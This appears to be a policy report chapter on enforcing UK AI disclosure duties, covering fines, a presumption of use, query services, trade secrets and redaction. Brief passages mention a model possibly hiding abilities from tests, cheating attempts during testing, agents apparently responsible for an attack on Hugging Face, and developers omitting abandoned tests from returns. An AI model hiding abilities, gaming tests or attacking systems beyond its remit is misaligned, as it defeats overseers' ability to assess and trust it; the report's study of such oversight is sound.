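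British modern slavery statements show how poorly companies comply with a duty that nobody enforces. Since 2015, companies with a turnover of £36 million or more have had to publish a yearly statement, signed by a director, of what they have done to keep slavery out of their supply chains. A company may lawfully state that it has done nothing. An independent review for the government in 2019 cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. Research published by the Financial Reporting Council in 2022 found that only a third of the statements it examined were clear and easy to read. The main legal sanction is a court order, and ministers did not seek one in the first five years.

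The Online Safety Act 2023 is a better model because its information offences cover what companies tell the regulator. Ofcom can demand information and require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The named manager can also be guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the offence.

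These offences date only from January 2024, so there is little evidence that they have made executives more careful. They are also harder to enforce abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests, and 4chan's lawyer had already said it would not pay.

### When an honest declaration invites a lawsuit

An itemised declaration lets an honest executive sign, but it also helps copyright owners decide whom to sue. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk made AI vendors less willing to share information even on voluntary forms. Shen and colleagues point out that a private claimant under California's training data law must show that the failure to disclose caused her a financial loss, and that she can win only restitution or a court order. She therefore has more reason to sue for copyright infringement, and a candid disclosure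 gives her the evidence.

Suppose an accurate record would reveal 100,000 books that nobody could otherwise trace to the example developer, and that their owners would settle for $3,000 each, about the price in the Anthropic settlement. Honesty would cost the company $300 million. If it hides the books it pays nothing, unless the regulator finds out, when it pays the $300 million and a fine. On money alone, honesty is cheaper only if:

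q > D ÷ (D + F)

Here q is the chance of discovery, D is the cost of the lawsuits and F is the fine. The chance of discovery has to exceed one third if the fine is $600 million, and 99.7% if it is $1 million.

A limit on using the declaration in court would reduce D. British law has a narrow precedent in section 72 of the Senior Courts Act 1981. A defendant in an intellectual property case cannot refuse to answer a question on the grounds that the answer might reveal a related crime, but prosecutors generally cannot use the answer to prove that crime. A code could copy this rule, with an exception for prosecuting false declarations. The rule would not reassure developers much, because they mainly fear civil claims.

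Barring owners from using the record in any copyright claim would reassure developers more, but it would remove much of the reason for keeping one. A compromise would let a novelist use an entry to decide whom to sue and which documents to request, but require her to prove the copying from those documents. No British rule would bind an American court, however, and damages there for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 a work, so developers would probably still be cautious about what they filed in London.

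The code could give developers of existing models a period to rebuild their records without being fined for gaps. This period should not last too long, because British copyright claims normally expire six years after the copying. If it ended in 2030, claims over books copied in early 2023 could already have expired.

A developer could also avoid a fine by filing a plan to replace its unknown data. The example developer might agree to recheck the sites behind its 2.3 trillion unknown tokens and drop those that object before its next training run. This would not help people whose work is already in the current model. The plan also has to cost less than the expected fine for lying. If the plan would cost $20 million and a false mark has a 10% chance of discovery, the fine must be over $200 million, or the company will save money by marking the pages "opt-out respected".

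### A presumption of use

Under a presumption of use, the court assumes that a developer trained on a work unless the developer proves otherwise. A developer with missing records may be unable to do so and have to pay as a result. In its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (10 March 2026), the European Parliament asked for such a presumption against any provider that has not fully met its transparency duties, which would include an itemised list of every protected work used. A provider that lost in court, whether because of the presumption or on other evidence, would pay the owner's reasonable legal costs.

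Parliament passed the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but it is not binding (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promised only to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms". A consultation that closed on 3 November did list the presumption as an option, along with record-keeping duties, independent audits and court disclosure. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) stresses that the list does not indicate what the Commission prefers. Ámbito's *Once países de la Unión Europea piden una ley* reports that eleven governments have since asked for legislation, and that the Commission plans a package covering copyright for the second quarter of 2027.

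A French bill would go further. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), which senators passed unanimously on 8 April, an owner would need only an indication that her work was plausibly used. That indication could come from how the company developed or deployed the system, or from the system's output. The rule would also apply to cases already in court. According to the Sénat, France's Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, found no constitutional or EU law obstacle but recommended adjustments. CNews' *IA générative* (2026) reports that supporters expect the risk of lawsuits to push developers to document their sources and negotiate licences.

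The bill has stalled in the National Assembly. A committee approved it by 29 votes to 8, but the full Assembly ran out of time to examine it in June and again on 19 November. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* says it could return on 4 February. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, objects that a company could only prove it had not used a work by exposing trade secrets. An opinion piece, Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), calls such proof impossible.

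That is too strong for a developer with good records. Such a developer could let an expert sworn to secrecy search its data for the novel, and a hash filed before training would show that it had not altered the list since. The expert could not rule out data missing from the list, so the court would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Under the French bill, even a careful developer would have to make this showing whenever someone found a plausible indication that it had used a work. The Parliament's version is fairer because a developer can avoid the presumption by keeping the record.

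"Fully" is still a harsh condition for a record with billions of lines. A British version could apply the presumption only to the kind of material for which the record has a gap. If the example developer could not account for a collection of books, novelists would benefit from the presumption but photographers would not.

The presumption would also leave a large gap in Britain. It would not have saved Getty's training claim, because Getty lacked evidence of where Stability AI had copied its pictures. The European Parliament would close this gap by applying EU copyright law to any model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. British ministers have proposed neither the presumption nor a rule like this. Mondaq's *Navigating Copyright In The Age Of Generative AI* notes that the government's March report did not propose mandatory transparency, although over 90% of respondents to its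 consultation favoured disclosure.

Mensch would prefer a levy on the revenue of every AI provider operating commercially in Europe, with the money going to a fund for European creative work. At 1%, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay $200 million a year if all its revenue counted. Developers could disclose more freely if the payment also settled copyright claims. But creators could no longer refuse to have their work used for training, and the fund might pay people whose work nobody had used. The European Parliament asked the Commission to examine payment for past use but opposed a global licence for a flat fee.

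### False test returns

The same signatures and penalties would apply to test results, but the declaration would differ. The head of testing can attest to what the company did: "This return lists every test we started on the covered risks, including those we abandoned, and reports the results as we recorded them." Nobody can truthfully attest that a model is unable to help an attacker, because a test may miss an ability or the model may hide it.

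The example developer's return would be false if it left out the harder network test that the company abandoned. Counting the cheating attempts as failures would not make it false, because the return states the scoring rule. A declaration can also be honest but wrong, as OpenAI's might have been just after the attack on Hugging Face. The duty to correct it would have begun by 20 July 2026, when OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

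California's SB 53 handles this distinction well. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its own safety framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Britain could use the same exemption, as long as companies that skip the required checks cannot claim it.

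Fear of lawsuits should be a smaller problem with test results, because no outside owner has a claim over a test score. However, a company whose systems a model had broken into might use the return as evidence.

### Fines

The maximum fines differ enormously. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the last column of this table gives the chance of discovery at which honesty becomes cheaper in the example of the 100,000 books:

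| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, for comparison | $2 billion | 10% | 13% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $600 million | 3% | 33% |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.015% | 99.0% |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 99.7% |
| California SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 99.7% |
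| California AB 2013, each violation | $2,500 | About 0.00001% | Over 99.9% |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover safety documents, not training data, so their rows show only how well fines of that size would deter a false data record. The New York figures are those the governor's office announced in December 2025. The EU can fine a provider for breaking its duties and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request.

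According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a company can face the $1 million penalty for a missing document, a prohibited statement, an unreported incident, or a breach of its own framework. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For the example model, which cost about $50 million to train, the caps would be $5 million and $15 million.

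A fine per violation also depends on what counts as a violation. If a developer falsified all 40 tests in a return, the maximum under a rule like California's could be $1 million or $40 million, depending on whether the violation is the return or each test. Basing the fine on a percentage of worldwide revenue avoids this dispute, with a fixed minimum for laboratories that have raised a lot of money but sell little. Britain already uses a percentage in the Online Safety Act, and 3% would match what the same companies face in the EU.

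Even a 3% fine is not enough if discovery is unlikely, so the regulator needs money for audits as well as the power to fine. Rivals could also help, because a developer that pays for licences has a reason to expose one that falsely claims to have them. Shen and colleagues cite the juice company POM Wonderful, which sued Coca-Cola over a label it said was misleading. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 2014, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. Competitors can therefore supplement a regulator but should not replace it.

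### Correction orders, sales bans and deletion

The regulator should respond to most false or missing filings with a correction order that sets a deadline. If the example developer had marked 50 billion unlicensed tokens as licensed, the regulator could give it 30 days to change the entry, notify the owners it could identify and explain the error. A daily fine would discourage delay. The order would give the owners the facts they need to make a claim, though it would not compensate them.

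If a company refuses to file or correct a declaration, the regulator could stop it from supplying the model to British users. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the European Parliament wants to bar from the market any model whose developer has not observed EU copyright law. Because a sudden ban would also hurt hospitals and businesses that use the model, the regulator could begin by stopping sales to new customers and give existing ones several months to switch. If a company files a false test return about a dangerous ability, the regulator might have to act within days.

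A developer loses much less by deleting data than by deleting a model. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. American regulators have gone further in cases about personal data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

An order to delete the example model would cost the developer about $50 million in computing to train a replacement, plus months of lost sales. That would be out of proportion to a false entry covering a thousandth of the data, but might be justified if a company had knowingly built a model on a hidden pirate library. The Act would need to provide for such an order expressly because, after the High Court's ruling in the Getty case, the existing power to make a defendant hand over infringing copies would probably not cover a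 model. Deleting an open-weight model would also achieve little if people had already downloaded it.

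## Receiving, protecting and publishing what is filed

Clause 5 of the Holmes Bill would require developers to send their training data records and assurances to the AI Authority. Kyle wanted test results to go to the government's testing institute. Neither proposal settles who else may read the documents, which will affect how candid developers are.

### Four possible recipients

Of the candidates, only the AI Security Institute already has staff who could interpret a cybersecurity test. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the Institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one. ControlAI would solve this by making the Institute the regulator. The government once planned the milder step of giving the Institute a statutory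 footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

Enforcement powers could make that voluntary work harder. An engineer who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards can now call the Institute for help. If the Institute could fine her employer, the company's lawyers would want to read her notes first. British aviation avoids this problem by separating investigation from enforcement. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules.

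Losing companies' goodwill would matter less if the law required them to give access to their models. But a company required to hand over a model can still do so slowly and without explaining how to get the best results from it.

The committee of MPs wants a separate regulator, with the Institute supplying technical evidence. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a similar proposal from an independent research group for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The Act would need to let the regulator pass test returns to the Institute. The Institute could keep most of what it learns informally to itself, but should have to report anything that suggests a serious danger to the public to the regulator.

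A new body would take time to set up and would compete for scarce staff. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them dedicated to it, and reports their warning that legal powers alone are not enough. Narayan said in his October speech that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors, in 1833. He was arguing for expertise, but those inspectors also had the legal power to enter a mill, which the Institute's staff do not have at an AI company. The minister told Byrne in a letter (Narayan, 2026) that the government was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond.

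The AI Authority looks less suitable than clause 5 implies. In the Bill as introduced in 2023, the Authority has eleven functions, most of them about coordinating other regulators and watching for new risks. They include accrediting auditors, but not checking or publishing what developers file. Ministers could also dissolve the Authority by regulations, with Parliament's approval, and the Bill has no rule on what would then happen to the records.

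The Intellectual Property Office, which grants patents and registers trade marks, knows copyright law and already runs a public register of orphan works. But it has no experience of inspecting training runs and no use for the test results developers would file.

The new regulator is probably the best body to receive both filings, because checking a training data record takes much the same skills as checking a test: reading logs, comparing hashes and rerunning software. The Intellectual Property Office could run the public enquiry desk for creators. If Parliament enacted only the consent duty, the Office could receive the records too, provided it had money to hire auditors.

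### Who should read what

Different readers need different parts of the filings:

| Reader | What they should see | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with security clearance | Full test returns, transcripts and test materials for dangerous abilities | Government computers with no internet connection |
| Auditors appointed by the regulator | Full training data record, contracts and stored files | The developer's premises |
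| Rights holders | Entries that match their own works | Online query service |
| The public | Summary of tests and decisions, and the front page of the training data record | Regulator's website |

The public summary should give readers enough information to judge the regulator as well as the company. According to SCL, the committee believes that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits on risk, on what evidence, and who acts when a company breaches them. For the example developer's network test, the summary could state that the model broke into a simulated company network often enough to need stronger safeguards, and that the company released it with filters on. Officials would keep the instructions that worked best confidential.

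Filing with government alone can serve the testing duty, because officials are the ones who would act on a dangerous result. But it does little for a novelist, who has to bring her own copyright claim. Nothing in clause 5 would let her see the record or require the Authority to tell her that her book is in it.

### How a query service could work

She could use a query service to check whether her book is listed, without the corpus being published. Shen and colleagues point out that such a search works better for long and distinctive texts, because "overlap" between two documents has no precise definition.

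The developer's software breaks the training text into overlapping runs of 13 words and hashes each run, turning it into a number. The example developer's 11 trillion words would produce about 11 trillion hashes, or 88 terabytes at 8 bytes each. To save space, the software keeps only the hashes divisible by 50, which take up about 1.8 terabytes.

The novelist downloads a program that does the same to her book. A novel of 100,000 words has 99,988 runs, of which about 2,000 will have hashes divisible by 50. The program sends only those hashes, not the novel, to the query service, which compares them with each developer's index. If 1,900 of them match, the developer almost certainly had the book, whereas three matches more likely come from a review that quoted a few lines.

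The service then sends her the matching entries. If it finds nothing, it should tell her only that the record contains no match, since the record may be incomplete.

This index would miss many short poems. A 100-word poem has 88 runs, and there is a 17% chance that none of their hashes is divisible by 50. For short works, the developer would have to search the stored text directly. For photographs, the service could compare ISCC codes instead.

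The developer can back up a positive answer by using the hash it filed before training to prove that a given file was on the list. If it sorted the list by hash, it can also prove that an exact file was missing by showing the two neighbouring entries that the file would have fallen between. But changing one comma gives a file a different hash, so the regulator would still have to test the service with books it knows are in the data.

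A rival could try to map the developer's sources by submitting a page from each of the 30 million domains in the crawl. With a limit of 100 queries a day, this would take one account about 820 years, but 1,000 false accounts could do it in 300 days. The service should therefore check users' identities and have them declare that they own the work or act for the owner. Publishers and collecting societies could apply for a higher limit.

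### Trade secrets and xAI v Bonta

Developers most often object that their choice of training data is a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports the company's claim that AB 2013 gives competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models. Popular AI reports that xAI also argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

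This is partly true, because developers spend heavily on finding out which mixture of sources produces the best model, and a rival who knew the mixture could skip those experiments. CAIDP, a policy group that opposes xAI in the case, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that the company is claiming other people's copyright works and personal data as its own secret. That is a fair complaint about the individual works, but a list can be a trade secret even when every item on it is public, as a company's customer list can be.

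In his ruling of 4 March 2026, Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had difficulty with this argument because it had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI did better on free speech. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win on that claim, but he could suspend the law only if a win was likely.

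That is still the latest ruling in the case. One of the decisions that the appeal judges cited at November's hearing only partly favoured California. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that on 9 November the same appeals court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked it from requiring them to report supply chain emissions and climate-related financial risks. A training data summary combines facts about a developer's own actions with facts about its suppliers, so either side could use the emissions ruling.

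The outcome of the xAI lawsuit could also affect requirements to share test results. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, would endanger the safety disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces its brief supporting the challenged law, argues for a relaxed legal test for laws that require companies to give accurate information about their products.

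A British code could meet much of the trade secret objection by sending the details to a regulator and publishing only a summary. Bernal distinguished AB 2013, which makes companies address the public directly, from a duty to report to government. A developer could still challenge British regulations under the Human Rights Act, which protects property and expression, and courts can usually quash regulations that breach those rights. Tobacco companies challenged plain packaging on these grounds in 2016 and lost, because the court found that the benefit to public health justified the interference. A duty to publish every developer's exact data mixture would be harder to justify than a duty to let owners search for their own works.

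### Security, personal data and lawsuits

Publishing test results can help attackers. If the public return named the one model of five that gives useful help with a virus, and included the prompt that got past its filters, a criminal would know which model to use and how. But developers already publish long safety reports, so they evidently accept publication in itself. The code should let a company withhold a working attack method from the public, but not from officials, until it has fixed the weakness.

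A less obvious risk of publishing a list of web addresses is that someone can buy expired domains on it and change what later users of the list download. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that they could have altered 0.01% of a well-known image dataset this way for about $60. This is a good reason not to publish a crawler's full address list, especially if the developer plans to visit the same sites again. A query service avoids most of the risk.

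Personal data raises a similar problem. The address of a page on a health forum can contain a member's username, so publishing a list of such addresses would expose people who have nothing to do with AI. Hashing the addresses gives limited protection, because someone who suspects that a page is listed can hash its address and look for a match. But *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (MLex, 2026) reports the researchers' argument that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material. Auditors can look for both without anyone publishing the list.

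The last objection is that a searchable record would help copyright owners find grounds to sue. It would, and this is a benefit because the duty is meant to help owners enforce their rights. The legitimate worry is that some owners would sue over every match, including a quotation in a review. Search results should therefore show how much of the work matched and which licence the developer relies on. A publisher that sees its own contract number has no reason to sue, and a novelist with three matching lines has a weak case.

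### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a British public authority for information it holds. The Act already covers the AI Security Institute because it is part of a government department. It would cover a new regulator only if Parliament or ministers added the regulator to its list of public authorities. Parliament deliberately left the research agency ARIA off that list.

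Several exemptions could apply to a request for a developer's filings:

| Exemption | What it could protect | Must officials weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| National security (section 24) | Results on weapons or cyberattacks | Yes |
| International relations (section 27) | Findings that a foreign government shared in confidence | Yes |
| Personal data (section 40) | Names and usernames in the data record | Usually not under this Act, but data protection law applies |
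| Information given in confidence (section 41) | Material whose release would let the developer sue | Not under this Act, but the law of confidence has a public interest defence |
| Commercial interests (section 43) | Data mixtures, prices and unreleased products | Yes |
| Bar in another law (section 44) | Anything the code's own Act forbids officials to disclose | No |

Developers would probably want the bar in section 44, because it leaves officials no discretion. Ofcom works under such a bar. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to disclose information that Ofcom used its powers to obtain about a business, unless the business consents or an exception applies. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

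If a British code copied this bar without exceptions, a regulator could commit a crime by telling the novelist that her book was on the record. The Act should expressly allow answers from the query service, disclosures to the Institute, the police and the courts, and published notices of the regulator's fines.

Freedom of information requests could not replace the query service. The regulator might refuse the novelist's request on commercial grounds, and she could wait months for a ruling on her complaint. If the full record stays on the developer's computers, the regulator may not hold it, unless the developer keeps it on the regulator's behalf.

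### When redaction swallows the report

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments go to the state in confidence and are exempt from California's public records law. AB 2013 has no express exemption for trade secrets, which is part of the reason xAI sued.

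The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. Under the Act's code of practice, a company gives the AI Office a detailed Model Report and publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards.

Cuts that are each defensible can together make a document useless. The example developer's return has 40 tests with ten fields each. Its security team might remove the tools, the number of attempts and the effort spent, because these would help an attacker. Its lawyers might then remove the scoring rules, results and thresholds as trade secrets. Together, these cuts would remove 240 of the 400 fields. A reader could see that the company released the model with its filters on, but not how close the model came to being too dangerous to release.

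The code should name a few fields that a company can never remove from the public version: the kind of danger tested, whether the model crossed the threshold, and what the company did about it. The company could propose redacting anything else, and the regulator would read the full text before accepting or refusing. Each redaction could lapse after a year unless the company justified it again, since last year's data mixture is worth less to a rival. If the public could still learn nothing from the redacted version, the regulator could write its own summary.

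Anonymous statistics are a poor substitute when so few companies file. If the regulator reported that one of five developers had lost control of a model in July, journalists would soon work out which one it was.

### Sharing with foreign authorities

Regulators in different countries can expose false filings by comparing what they receive. If a developer reported a 30% success rate to London and 18% to Brussels for the same test of the same model, neither regulator would notice the discrepancy unless they compared the filings. SCL reports that the committee wants Britain to seek cooperation on safety assessments and incident reporting during its G20 presidency.

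The Enterprise Act 2002 offers a precedent for rules on sharing filings with foreign authorities. It lets British authorities send certain business information to foreign ones for investigations and legal proceedings, after considering how serious the matter is and whether the other country protects the information adequately. A code could also bar the recipient from passing a filing on without British consent, though a foreign court or legislature might still order the recipient to produce it.

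Burnham has offered other countries the Institute's expertise, 10 Downing Street reports, and the G20 includes China and Russia. Teaching another government how to test a model is much safer than telling it which American model is best at breaking into power stations. Washington has already delayed British access to some models and would probably object to Britain sharing such findings. Detailed findings should go only to close allies, under a written agreement, but warnings should go to any country affected. If a model has broken into a hospital's computers in another country, officials there need to know within hours.

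### Protecting the store

A regulator that collected every leading developer's test findings would hold a record of the weaknesses in the world's most capable models. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would try to steal it. In November 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the prime minister believed the attackers had used AI tools. He said there was no evidence that they had taken personal data. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

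The safest approach would be for the regulator to collect only the test returns and the hashes, and leave transcripts, test materials and training data with the developer until it needs them for an investigation. The regulator could use the hashes to detect any later tampering, but they would not stop a developer from deleting the files, so the Act would need to make deletion an offence.

It is less clear whether the returns should be kept in one place. Suppose a single well-guarded store has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, while five smaller stores, one per developer, have a 2% chance each. The yearly chance of losing at least one company's returns is 1% with the single store and about 10% with five, but a break-in at the single store exposes all five companies. Separate stores make that worst outcome much less likely only if they do not share software and passwords. For findings about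 weapons, where the worst outcome matters most, separate encrypted files with separate keys are probably worth the trouble.

Even if the regulator's computers are secure, its staff could leak what they have read. When Matt Clifford took his job at Anthropic, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what would stop commercially valuable information from leaving ARIA, the agency he chaired. An official who had read five companies' returns would be an even more useful recruit. The regulator should log every file its staff open and bar those who read the most sensitive ones from working for a developer for a year after they leave. It should pay them during that year, or it will struggle to hire anyone good enough to understand the returns.
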